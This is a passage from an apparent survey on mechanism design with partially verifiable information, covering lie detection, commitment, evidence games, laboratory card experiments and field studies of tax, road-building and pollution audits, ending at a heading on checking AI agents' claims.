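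Suppose everyone starts with a belief of 0.3 that the product is good and accepts it once that belief reaches 0.5. If public information costs the firm nothing, lowering the checking cost far enough makes the test more informative. When the highest checking cost is 1/2, good news raises the audience's belief to 0.71 instead of 0.5, because the firm wants fewer of its recommendations to fail a check.

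If public information is expensive enough for the firm to produce, cheaper checking makes that information less precise. The firm leaves some doubt after bad news so that a few people will check for themselves and discover a good product. This happens when the firm's cost parameter exceeds 2. When the parameter is 4, bad news would be conclusive if nobody could check. If people can check and the highest checking cost is 1, bad news leaves a belief of 0.09 that the product is good. If the highest checking cost is 1/2, the firm runs no test.

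Lower checking costs can hurt both the firm and, on average, the people deciding whether to check. When the cost parameter is 2.5 and the highest checking cost falls from 0.71 to 0.5, the firm drops its test and the share of people who check rises from 42% to 60%. People's average loss, including what they spend on checking, still rises from 0.195 to 0.21, and the firm's payoff falls from 0.24 to 0.18.

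These figures assume that everybody needs the same degree of confidence before accepting. If the required confidence is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, checking overturns exactly as many acceptances as it creates, so making it easier or harder doesn't change the firm's total. When people share their findings, those who expect to hear from others check less themselves. The audience can then know less on average and still be better off, because it does less checking.

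### Which assumptions drive the answers

| Model | What the sender wants | Who can commit | Effect of better detection or cheaper checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balbuzanov | Slightly more than the truth warrants | Nobody | Can end lying, even at low detection rates |
| Dziuda and Salas | As much as possible | Nobody | Fewer low types lie |
| Sadakane and Tam | As much as possible | Nobody | Middle types stay honest, low types lie |
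| Min and Ederer | A sale | Sender | More lying about bad products, up to a threshold |
| Lukyanov and Safaryan | Acceptance by many receivers | Sender | Public information can become finer or coarser |

Whether detection backfires depends most on the sender's ability to commit. Min and Ederer examine this by letting the seller's policy bind her only some of the time. In the example with 30 good products, at p = 0.25, she can cancel out the detector completely only if the policy binds her at least 3/7 of the time.

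With less commitment, a better detector can hurt the buyer. Suppose the policy binds one time in three. While p is below 5/14 (about 0.36), the buyer does not trust even an unflagged "good", so the seller does best by calling her good products bad and letting the detector expose the lie. As p approaches 5/14, this makes the buyer right about 81% of the time. Just above 5/14, an unflagged "good" becomes just credible enough for the buyer to trust, so the seller goes back to overstating quality and the buyer is right only 70% of the time.

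Commitment also reverses which helps the buyer more, detecting lies or inspecting the product. Against Min and Ederer's committed seller, the buyer is right in 77.5% of cases if inspection reveals the true quality a quarter of the time, regardless of what she says. With a lie detector that has the same success rate, he is right in only 70%, because the seller can adjust how often she lies but cannot affect how often inspection reveals the quality. Sadakane and Tam's buyer prefers the detector because his seller has no policy to adjust, and his suspicion after catching a lie can hurt her more than the truth would.

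## Which decision rules can be enforced when only some lies can be ruled out?

In the tax, grant and hiring examples, the receiver mostly looked for the cheapest way to give senders a reason to report honestly. This assumes that he loses nothing by insisting on honesty. A result called the revelation principle shows that the assumption is correct when nobody can check the messages, but if checks rule out only some lies, the best rule may depend on some senders lying.

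Here, a receiver can *enforce* a decision rule if he can commit to a mechanism under which every type of agent, acting in her own interest, gets the decision the rule assigns to her.

### Why honest reports are enough when nobody can check

The *revelation principle* for cheap talk is that if any mechanism enforces a rule, then so does one that asks the sender for her type and gives her no reason to lie.

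To see why, take any mechanism in which a seller of type t does best by sending the message m(t). Replace it with a form on which she states her type, and have the shopkeeper promise to act as if she had sent the best message for that type. If a seller of type s writes t on the form, she gets the decision that follows m(t). She could have had that decision under the old mechanism by sending m(t), but she did best by sending m(s), so she has no reason to lie on the form.

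This means the designer only has to check, for each pair of types, whether one would gain by posing as the other, instead of searching through every possible mechanism.

The proof requires that every type can send every message. Suppose that m(t) includes a certificate that type s lacks. An agent of type s could not have copied type t under the old mechanism, but she can still write t on the form, so she may now have a reason to lie that she did not have before.

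### The nested range condition

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the revelation principle still holds. In their model, an agent of type t can report only the types in a set M(t), which always includes t itself. The receiver hears the report and decides.

Their answer is the *nested range condition*. If one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first must be able to pass for the third. In symbols,

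if t₂ ∈ M(t₁) and t₃ ∈ M(t₂), then t₃ ∈ M(t₁)

The revelation principle holds for all possible preferences if and only if M meets this condition. Cheap talk meets it, since every type can report anything. Dye's model also meets it, since a seller with a certificate can claim not to have one.

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, sets out Green and Laffont's example of how the principle fails. In the shopkeeper's case, suppose products come in three grades. A seller can exaggerate by one grade without being found out, but not by two, and she cannot understate the grade. Decision a is not to buy, decision b is to buy, and every seller prefers b.

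| True grade | Grades the seller can report | Decision the shopkeeper wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | 1 or 2 | a |
| 2 (medium) | 2 or 3 | b |
| 3 (good) | 3 | b |

No mechanism with honest reports enforces the rule (a, b, b), because the shopkeeper would have to buy whenever a seller reports 2. The seller of a poor product would then report 2 as well, and the shopkeeper would buy the poor product.

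The shopkeeper can enforce this rule by buying only from sellers who report 3. The seller of a medium product then exaggerates and makes the sale, but the seller of a poor one cannot exaggerate enough to report 3. The shopkeeper therefore buys exactly the products he wants, even though he knows that many of the reports are false.

Requiring honest reports can reduce the shopkeeper's earnings in this example. For honest reporting, type 1 must do at least as well by reporting 1 as by reporting 2, and type 2 at least as well by reporting 2 as by reporting 3. Since everyone wants a sale, the chance of a purchase can then never rise with quality. Suppose the three grades are equally common, and the shopkeeper gains 1 on a medium or good product and loses 1 on a poor one. The rule (a, b, b) earns him 2/3 per offer on average, while the best honest rule, which is to buy everything, earns 1/3. If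 he lost 2 on a poor product, no honest rule would earn him anything.

The same problem arises whenever a check catches large lies but misses small ones, because two small lies can add up to a large one. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) gives the example of a GPS logger that checks where someone claims to be. If the logger is accurate to 10 metres, a person can claim to be 8 metres from her true position without being caught. Someone standing at that second position could claim to be another 8 metres along, but the first person would be caught if she claimed to be there, 16 metres from her true position.

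### Asking for a particular piece of evidence

Strausz attributes the failure to the use of a single report in Green and Laffont's model as both a statement of the sender's type and evidence for it. He separates the two. The seller first freely states her type, and the mechanism then tells her which evidence to produce. In the example, a seller who says "medium" must then successfully present her product as good, which a seller with a poor product cannot do. Every seller therefore states her type truthfully, and the shopkeeper enforces (a, b, b). Strausz proves that the revelation principle always holds in this form.

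It also gives a simple test of whether the receiver can enforce a rule. Each type must be able to produce some piece of evidence that is unavailable to every type who would prefer the first type's decision to their own.

However, the receiver may lack the power to demand evidence. Many legal systems, for instance, recognise a right to remain silent. Strausz gives an example with two types, each of whom is supposed to get the decision she likes less. Each holds one document that the other lacks, and both hold a third. If the receiver must respond to whatever document the sender chooses to show, he has to choose a decision for the shared one. Whichever he chooses, one type prefers it to the decision she is supposed to get, so she will show that document. The problem disappears if there is an outcome that every type dislikes, such as a fine, because he can impose it on anyone who shows a document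 he does not want to see.

### When evidence fits the condition

Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, derive the set M from the documents that people hold. They call evidence *normal* if each type can make one presentation that proves as much as all her possible presentations together. Any type that can make that presentation can also make all her others. Normal evidence therefore satisfies the nested range condition. Evidence is normal whenever people can show everything they have, which Bull and Watson think is common in practice.

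A time limit can restrict which decision rules an employer can enforce. Suppose a job candidate has time to present only one project. Xavier has only a maths project, Zoe has only a coding project, and Yasmin has one of each. To hire Xavier and Yasmin but not Zoe, the employer must have Yasmin present her maths project. To hire Yasmin and Zoe but not Xavier, he must have her present her coding project. He cannot hire Yasmin alone, because either Xavier or Zoe can present the same kind of project as she does. If she could present both, he could enforce any of these rules.

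When evidence is not normal, the order in which people speak can matter too. Bull and Watson give an example that amounts to this. A contractor deserves a bonus from the client in situations X and Z but not in Y. Both of them know the situation, but the adjudicator does not. The client can show one document, which must be Q in X and R in Z but can be either in Y.

Suppose that the contractor and the client report at the same time, and that the client shows Q in situation Y. If the contractor says "X" and the client says "Y", the adjudicator cannot tell who is lying, because Q exists in both situations. If the client shows R instead, the adjudicator has the same problem when the contractor says "Z". But if the contractor has to speak first, the client can show R to refute a false claim of X, or Q to refute a false claim of Z. The contractor therefore tells the truth. Bull and Watson prove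 that, with normal evidence, taking turns makes no difference to what the adjudicator can enforce.

Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, are less confident that the nested range condition usually holds. After translating it into economic terms, they conclude that it may be too restrictive, and Strausz credits them with natural examples in which it fails. They therefore study what a receiver can enforce when he doesn't insist on honesty and can use payments. In one case, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation. The buyer has a reason to understate what the product is worth to him, and the seller to overstate her cost, so some worthwhile trades may fail. They show that partial verification can make efficient trade possible where it otherwise would not be. Ruling out some of these lies helps because the mechanism no longer has to reward people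 for not telling them.

### Tests that an impostor sometimes passes

In Green and Laffont's model, a sender either can or cannot pass for another type. Real checks are less clear-cut. For example, an online service that verifies student status for discounts will accept some people who are not students. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) therefore replaces the sets M(t) with pass-or-fail tests. The sender reports her type, the receiver chooses one test, and her chance of passing depends on her true type.

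Any sender can fail a test on purpose, so failing doesn't prove that the sender was unable to pass. Ball and Kattwinkel cite Myerson's remark that a good pianist can play badly but a bad one cannot play well. A piano test can therefore help someone who wants to reward good pianists, but not someone who wants to reward bad ones.

The *authentication rate* α(t′|t) is the probability that a sender of type t passes the test that the receiver gives to people who claim to be t′. Green and Laffont's model is the special case in which every rate is 0 or 1. The rates depend on which test the receiver uses for each claim, and the obvious test is not always the best. Suppose the shopkeeper has two tests.

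| True grade | Chance of passing the "medium" test | Chance of passing the "good" test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |

The buyer wants to buy half of the medium products and as few poor ones as possible. He could give the medium test to anyone who says "medium" and toss a coin after each pass to decide whether to buy. Medium products would then sell half the time, and poor products called medium would sell 25% of the time. If he gives the good test instead and buys after every pass, medium products still sell half the time, but poor products called medium sell only 10% of the time. The good test is better, even though honest sellers of medium products fail it half the time. If poor products passed the good test at least 25% of the time, the medium test with a coin toss would do at least as well.

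Ball and Kattwinkel call a test *most-discerning* for a type if it can stand in for every other test in this way. The receiver must be able to convert its results, if necessary with a lottery, so that this type passes exactly as often as on the other test and no other type passes more often. If every type has such a test, the receiver loses nothing by always giving it to whoever claims to be that type, and he can again restrict himself to honest reports. When honest senders always pass their own test, the authentication rates must satisfy

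α(t₃|t₂) × α(t₂|t₁) ≤ α(t₃|t₁)

for any three types. Passing directly for type 3 must be at least as easy as passing for type 2 and then, independently, passing from type 2 to type 3. In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.1, so the condition fails. If every rate is 0 or 1, the inequality is exactly the nested range condition.

This separates imperfect checks that are safe to combine with honest reports from those that may not be. The GPS logger with a sharp 10-metre limit fails the condition, but a check whose miss rate falls exponentially with the size of the lie satisfies it. So does a lie detector that misses every lie with the same probability ε, as in Balbuzanov's model, because ε² is never more than ε.

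Ball and Kattwinkel use the exponential case to show how much a shop can gain from checking its customers' claims. Suppose customers' valuations of a product are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the product costs the shop nothing. A customer who understates her valuation by z passes the check with probability e^(−5z), so she passes 61% of the time if she understates it by 0.1 and 22% if by 0.3. If she fails, she pays nothing and leaves without the product.

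Without a check, the shop's best option is to charge everyone 0.5, which earns 0.25 per customer. With the check, the formulas give a price that rises with the reported valuation.

| Reported valuation | Price |
|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | No sale |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 |

The shop now earns about 0.36 per customer, and would earn 0.5 if it could observe valuations perfectly. Customers' right to walk away limits what it can earn. If the shop could punish customers who failed the check as harshly as it liked, even a weak check would be almost as good as a perfect one, as in Becker's argument about fines.

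### Checks in place of payments

Designers often use prices to discourage lying. The winner of an auction has to pay, so a company that values a licence at 3 has no reason to claim it is worth 10. Computer scientists have studied cases where the receiver cannot charge and has to rely on checks instead.

In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) take a decision rule that prices could enforce and ask which lies the receiver must be able to catch if he charges nothing. They call a lie *harmless* if the sender would never prefer its result to the result of telling the truth, so the receiver needs to catch only the other lies. With a single licence, understating its value is harmless because it can only make a company lose the licence, so the receiver needs to catch only overstatement.

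In an application by Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre, a government allocates business licences for several cities. It can verify that a winner has enough stock to supply the cities it bid for, which prevents overbidding. This check is enough if each company wants one particular bundle of cities, but it can fail if a company would accept either of two. Suppose that a company values bundle A at 10 and bundle B at 8, and that prices of 5 and 1 would have enforced the government's rule. At those prices the company would choose B, which gives it a net gain of 7 instead of 5. Without prices it would rather have A, and it can get A by claiming that B is worth only 2, a lie that a check for overbidding does not catch.

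Rules that use lotteries can need much more checking than deterministic rules. Ceppi and colleagues find that many lies are harmless if the rule is deterministic, or if it picks at random among deterministic rules that are each truthful. Far fewer lies are harmless if honesty is optimal only on average over the lottery.

Ferraioli and Ventre combine checks with fines, for people who may not reason well about what others will do. They want honesty to be *obviously* best, meaning that the worst result of telling the truth is at least as good as the best result of lying. If the receiver has some chance of catching any given lie, he can enforce any rule in this way by setting the expected fine to at least the most a liar could gain. A higher fine allows fewer checks. With 1,000 people and a maximum gain of G, an average of five checks is enough if the fine is 200G, although they concede that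 such fines may be impossible to enforce.

The reduction in checks depends on the receiver being able to check anyone. Ferraioli and Ventre show that when he cannot check some people, choosing a public project can require him to check a fixed share of the population, however large the population is. This holds even if people ignore small gains from lying.

A receiver who is willing to accept dishonest reports also has a harder computation to do. He can find out whether honest reports can enforce a rule by comparing the types in pairs, but for dishonest reports he may have to consider every way of assigning decisions to reports. With 2 decisions and 30 types, there are about a billion ways. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011), in *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”*, stand by their earlier proof that the problem is hard in general. The proof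 encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, as a question about which rules partial verification can enforce.

They accept Lan Yu's correction to a different result. They had claimed that a version of the nested range condition determines whether honest reports are enough when the receiver can also use payments, but Yu proved that the right condition is a slightly weaker one, strong decomposability. The hardness result does not depend on that claim. A receiver who can demand particular evidence avoids the difficulty, because Strausz's test considers one type at a time.

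### When commitment gains the receiver nothing

All these results assume that the receiver can bind himself to a rule, but in one large class of problems he does just as well without binding himself. Glazer and Rubinstein found this for yes-or-no decisions, and *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) extended it to rewards of any size. In that paper's model, a sender holds some evidence, can show all or part of it, and always wants the highest reward. The receiver wants the reward to match what she deserves.

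The 2015 working paper of *Evidence Games* illustrates the result with a professor who negotiates her salary with a dean who wants to pay her what she is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news to show and are worth 90, and the other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Without commitment, professors behave like Dye's sellers. Those with good news show it and receive 90, and the rest stay silent and receive their average value, 50.

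The dean could not do better by announcing a salary policy in advance. He would like to pay professors with bad news less than those with no news, but a professor with bad news will reveal it only if that pays at least as well as silence. He therefore cannot gain by separating the two groups, and the best policy he could commit to pays the same salaries, 90 and 50.

The result needs several conditions, and Hart and colleagues give a counterexample for each one they drop. A sender must always be able to show everything she has. If one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first must be able to pass for the third, which is the nested range condition again. The receiver's payoff must be smooth and have a single peak, whatever he believes about the sender's type.

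All types must also want the same thing. Suppose half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad news and are worth 30. Suppose also that those with bad news now want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings extra duties. Without commitment, nobody reveals anything and the dean pays everyone 45. With commitment, he can offer 30 for bad news and 75 for silence. Professors with bad news then reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean overpays the silent professors by 15 but pays the others correctly, whereas without commitment he is off by 15 for everyone. He needs commitment because once he knows that a silent professor is worth 60, he no longer wants to pay her 75.

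The last condition slightly favors the whole truth. A sender reveals everything if doing so leaves her no worse off, and there is a tiny chance that she reveals everything regardless. This rules out equilibria that depend on implausible suspicions. For example, a dean might ignore all good news because he assumes that anyone who shows it is hiding bad news, so nobody bothers to show it.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, prove a similar result for several senders at once, such as departments that compete for a post. The receiver needs neither commitment nor randomisation, and he can make honesty optimal for each sender whatever the others say. They assume that evidence is normal, that the senders' types are independent, and that each sender cares only about her own type and the decision. They also assume that the receiver's payoff is a weighted sum of the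 senders' payoffs, with weights that depend on their types. They relax an earlier condition by allowing some types of a sender to want the exact opposite of what her other types want. For instance, some residents might want a new hospital, while others would rather not pay for it.

Their explanation generalises the dean's problem. Suppose that several types of a department look the same to the receiver in equilibrium. He would like to treat the better ones more generously, and they would like that too, so they must lack the evidence to set themselves apart, and commitment can't give them that evidence. He would also like to treat the worse ones less generously, but they would have to reveal themselves, which they will do only for a reward.

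Suppose that each department's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and that it can prove this value half the time. With Dye's evidence, the best rule treats a department that proves nothing as having a value of 0.414, the value given to silence in the certificate example. The post goes to the department that proves the highest value above 0.414. If none does, it can go to any of them. This looks much like the favoured-agent rule for costly checks.

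Ben-Porath and colleagues use this resemblance to find the best rule for costly checks. They subtract the cost of a check from each candidate's value and pretend that every type except the weakest can prove her value for free. They also add a bonus to the weakest type's value, because the more often she wins, the fewer checks the receiver needs to keep her honest. In the grant example, where a check cost 0.08, this method gives the same threshold of 0.4 as before.

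The two problems still differ on commitment. In an evidence game, the sender supplies the proof at no cost to the receiver, who then makes the best decision he can. Under the favoured-agent rule, the agency has to pay to check claims it already believes, so without commitment it is tempted to skip the checks, just as the receiver is in the inspection game.

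## Do people lie less when their claims can be checked?

In the models so far, a sender lies whenever lying benefits him, and a receiver draws the right conclusion from whatever he hears. People in experiments don't reliably do either. Many senders reveal more than is in their interest when nobody can check their claims. Receivers are too trusting of senders who stay silent when they could have proved their claims.

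Whether checks reduce lying seems to depend on what a caught liar has to lose. In the laboratory experiment closest to the one-test models, a check hardly changed how often senders with bad news lied, but it made receivers much better at telling good news from bad. Stricter checking reduced misreporting by taxpayers in Denmark, village officials in Indonesia and auditors in India, who had money or reputations at stake.

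### Too much honesty and too little suspicion

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model in the laboratory. The sender saw one of five numbers and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a fixed bias. As theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But at large biases they conveyed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they would in equilibrium. Later experiments have often found the same *overcommunication*.

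One explanation is that some people dislike lying. Another is that some don't reason far enough ahead. A sender who expects the receiver to take her literally exaggerates only by the amount of her bias, so a receiver who thinks one step further can still work out the true number.

When claims can be proved, the unravelling argument predicts that only senders with the worst information will stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, gave each sender a number that she could report truthfully or keep to herself. She earned more when the receiver guessed a higher number, so everyone except those with the lowest number should have reported. Senders with high numbers usually did, but many with low numbers stayed silent, and they earned more by doing so because receivers guessed too high after silence. Feedback over repeated rounds brought behaviour closer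 to the prediction, whereas buyers in Grossman's model need no such experience.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied both whether messages were verifiable and how firmly the sender had to keep to a reporting policy she had chosen in advance, all in one experiment. Theory predicts that without commitment, messages convey no information if they are unverifiable and full information if they are verifiable. A sender who can commit does best by revealing some of her information but not all, whether or not messages are verifiable. In the earlier example with 30 good products in 100, she would reveal just enough for the buyer to buy 60. Commitment should therefore make unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable messages less informative.

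Participants responded to commitment in both of these directions. Some senders, however, behaved as though they could not commit at all. They revealed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when messages were not. Verifiable messages therefore conveyed more information than unverifiable ones even under full commitment, where the theory predicts no difference.

A sender with a lot of evidence can also mislead by choosing which parts to show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues used an experiment to compare the effects of this selection with those of simply hiding evidence. The results confirmed the main qualitative predictions and suggested that selection was the more important distortion.

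### One check on two claims

In these experiments, either every message could be checked or none could. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, instead let the receiver see the truth about one of two claims. Their game follows Glazer and Rubinstein's hiring problem, with playing cards in place of test scores.

The sender sees two cards, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. The hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11, as they do in 36 of the 81 combinations. She tells the receiver what both cards are, truthfully or not, and he accepts or rejects the hand. She earns a point whenever he accepts, and he earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In half of the treatments, the threshold is 9 instead of 11, so most hands are good.

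Burdea and her co-authors compared three arrangements at each bar. In one, the receiver had only the message. In another, he heard the message and then chose a card to look at. In the third, the sender chose which card to show him. The participants were 540 students at the University of Nottingham. Each played 30 rounds with randomly drawn partners and earned 50 pence for every point. The experimenters used the same card draws in all three arrangements, so luck with the cards cannot explain the differences.

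In theory, the receiver should ignore the message if he can't check it. He should reject everything at the higher bar, which would make him right 56% of the time, and accept everything at the lower bar, which would make him right 66% of the time. With a check, his best equilibrium at the higher bar is to accept exactly those hands that contain a 7 or better, the counterpart of the 2/3 rule for job candidates. He then misjudges 15 of the 81 combinations, so he is right 81% of the time. At the lower bar, the cutoff is 6 and he is right 89% of the time.

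These figures are the same whoever chooses the card. The prediction that it doesn't matter who chooses was fragile, though, because both games also have worse equilibria. If the sender chooses, the receiver may even do no better than with no card.

| Bar | Who chooses the card | Bad hands described truthfully | Receiver's points per round | Receiver's best equilibrium | Sender's points per round |
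|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | No card shown | 12% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 11 | Receiver | 19% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 11 | Sender | 20% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 9 | No card shown | 16% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 9 | Receiver | 19% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 9 | Sender | 23% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Senders misdescribed about four in five bad hands even when the receiver would see one of the cards. They were slightly more truthful than without a check, but none of the differences for bad hands is statistically significant. Receivers still gained a great deal, and at the higher bar they were right more than three-quarters of the time, up from about half. Senders gained too, because receivers accepted more of the good hands.

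The check did change how senders lied. At the higher bar, senders inflated a bad hand to exactly 11 only 22% of the time without a check, compared with 42% when the receiver chose the card to check and 35% when the sender chose it. A sender who holds a 7 and a 2 and expects the receiver to see the 7 can't safely call it a 9, so she does better to report the 7 truthfully and call the 2 a 4. When senders chose the card, 79% of those whose bad hand included a 7 or better told the truth in the higher of their two claims and inflated the other to reach the bar. When the receiver chose, 61% did.

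### Does it help to choose what to check?

Under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule for this game, the receiver looks at the card with the higher claim. At the bar of 11, when the sender claimed a good hand and named two different numbers, receivers followed this rule only 65% of the time, and none of them followed it every time. Senders found it much easier to choose which card to show. They showed their higher card in 96% of cases, and 60% of them always did. As a result, when a hand contained a 7 or better, the receiver saw such a card 97% of the time if the sender chose the card and 66% of the time if the receiver chose it.

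Receivers who chose the card used it to look for lies. They found a false claim in 30% of the hands that senders said were good, and rejected nearly all of those hands. If the card matched the claim, they usually accepted, even when the card was low. When the sender chose the card, it almost always matched the claim, so receivers paid attention to how high it was. Receivers made different mistakes in the two cases.

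| Hand, with a bar of 11 | Prediction | Accepted when the receiver chose | Accepted when the sender chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with a 7 or better | Accept | 88% | 87% |
| Good, without one | Reject | 69% | 43% |
| Bad, with a 7 or better | Accept | 44% | 68% |
| Bad, without one | Reject | 23% | 14% |

When receivers chose which card to see, they detected many bad hands with one strong card, which they tend to accept when they see only that card. But they also accepted more hands that were weak all round than when the sender chose. These differences almost exactly cancelled out, and once the rates are weighted by how often each kind of hand occurred, receivers accepted 28% of bad hands under either arrangement. They accepted 87% of good hands when they chose the card and 83% when the sender did. Neither side's earnings differed significantly between the two arrangements, although only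 the receivers who chose the card earned statistically close to the theoretical maximum.

Receivers could have earned even more. Burdea and colleagues calculated what various fixed strategies would have earned against the senders' actual behaviour at the bar of 11. A receiver who checked at random and accepted every claim of a good hand that survived the check would have earned 0.79. One who checked the higher claim, and accepted only if the sender claimed a good hand and the checked card was truthfully reported and at least a 7, would have earned 0.85. This is more than 99% of what the best possible response to these senders would have earned. It also exceeds the 0.81 in the best equilibrium, because some real senders admitted to a bad hand or misreported the card the receiver would have checked.

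Receivers may have missed this strategy out of habit. Random checking may be sensible for people who think of their task as catching liars, and it is the best rule in some persuasion problems. Burdea and her co-authors also suggest an illusion of control, in which choosing the card makes a receiver overconfident about what he can learn from it. They point to an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang, in which buyers who could choose among several sellers were less sceptical than buyers who faced only one. They caution that control might matter more when evidence is harder to interpret.

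### Taxpayers, road builders and pollution auditors

The liars caught in Nottingham lost at most one point. Tax offices can impose heavier penalties, and Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, worked with the Danish tax authority to study how taxpayers respond. They drew a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen members of both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others gave a probability of one half.

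Danish tax returns can be partly checked without an audit, because employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority. For other income, such as self-employment earnings, the authority relies largely on what taxpayers report themselves. Audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income.

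Both past audits and letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letters had a larger effect when they said an audit was certain. Neither affected the income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. The deterrence condition predicts this pattern, in which people tell the truth about the part of a tax return that others can check.

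In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant. Randomly selected villages learned, after winning the grant but before starting work, that the central audit agency would inspect their project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. To make the threat believable, they did a first round of audits during construction, in one village in each selected subdistrict.

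Olken measured the misreporting separately from the audits. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears in honest construction. Olken then compared his estimate of each road's cost with what the village said it had spent. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

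Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of money that went missing by about eight percentage points. Almost a fifth was still missing in the audited villages, which implies a little over a quarter elsewhere, so most of the loss remained even with an audit rate of 100%.

The likely reason is that an audit can fail to detect theft. The auditors' findings partly agreed with the engineers', but the great majority concerned faulty procedures and would not have proved theft. Prosecutions were also rare.

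To become honest, the officials had to build more road; they could not simply report lower costs, because the total they reported had to match the grant. *Controlling Corruption*, a policy summary of the experiment, notes that audits led villages to use more materials but did not change the prices they reported. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their own relatives, which suggests that some of them replaced one kind of favour with another.

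Olken also had villagers do the checking. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in others they added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but on average the missing share did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Workers know what they were paid and have a reason to object if the accounts are wrong, whereas the loss from too little gravel in a road is spread across the village. The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

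A receiver who relies on hired inspectors has to worry about their honesty too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to submit yearly pollution audits to the regulator, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did.

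In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, a regulator changed the auditing rules for about half. It assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the pollution limit. The plants under these rules also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

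### Fear of detection, dislike of lying or better use of messages?

Communication can improve because senders fear detection, because they dislike lying, or because receivers make better use of the messages. A study that records only the final outcome cannot show which of these caused the improvement.

People's dislike of lying is easiest to see when their claims can't be checked. In the Nottingham sessions without checks, senders truthfully described 12% to 16% of their bad hands, although doing so almost guaranteed that they would get nothing if receivers responded sensibly. People seem to be more honest when their lie isn't directed against someone else. Burdea and colleagues cite research in which only about 20% of people typically lie when they report privately on something that determines their own pay. The figure is close to 80% in some cheap-talk games.

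Even an honest message may not show much dislike of lying. When senders at the higher bar chose which card to show, they told the truth about 24% of bad hands without a 7 or better, which receivers would probably have rejected anyway. They told the truth about only 7% of bad hands with such a card, where a lie was likely to work.

Senders with bad hands had little reason to fear detection. An honest one could expect rejection, so she lost nothing by being caught, which means L was zero in the deterrence condition. Senders with good hands did have something to lose. Without a check, they misdescribed about a fifth of these hands, perhaps to make them look more convincing. Such a lie becomes risky once the receiver can see a card, and truthful descriptions of good hands rose from 81% to 92% when receivers chose the card at the higher bar. They also rose in the other three comparisons, though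 only one of those three increases is statistically significant.

Receivers benefited mostly from seeing the card itself. At the higher bar, a receiver with no information could be right 56% of the time. Looking at a random card and ignoring the message could raise this to 75%, and making the best use of both could raise it to 85%. Reading the messages perfectly could therefore add about ten percentage points. The actual receivers were right 78% of the time, so they gained about three of those ten points.

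Among the field studies, the Danish tax letters come closest to isolating fear of detection. Any letter from the tax office might remind people of their duty, but people responded more strongly to letters that threatened a certain audit than to those that gave a 50% chance of one, and that difference is hard to explain by conscience. Olken's result also reflects the threat of an audit more than its consequences, since his engineers measured the roads before the final audits, but his study cannot separate fear of punishment from fear of embarrassment at a village meeting. The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, so its overall effect does not show whether independence from the factories or the repeated measurements did more to keep auditors honest.

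Laboratory experimenters can count every lie because they know what card each sender saw. Danish auditors could count only the evasion they found, so their figures are a minimum, and Olken had to dig up roads to get a more complete measure. But a laboratory game also fixes in advance what a sender can lie about and who checks the claim. Outside the laboratory, officials in Indonesia could put relatives on the payroll instead of lying about what was checked, and factories in Gujarat had been choosing their own inspectors.

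## Which claims of an AI agent can be checked, and by what means?

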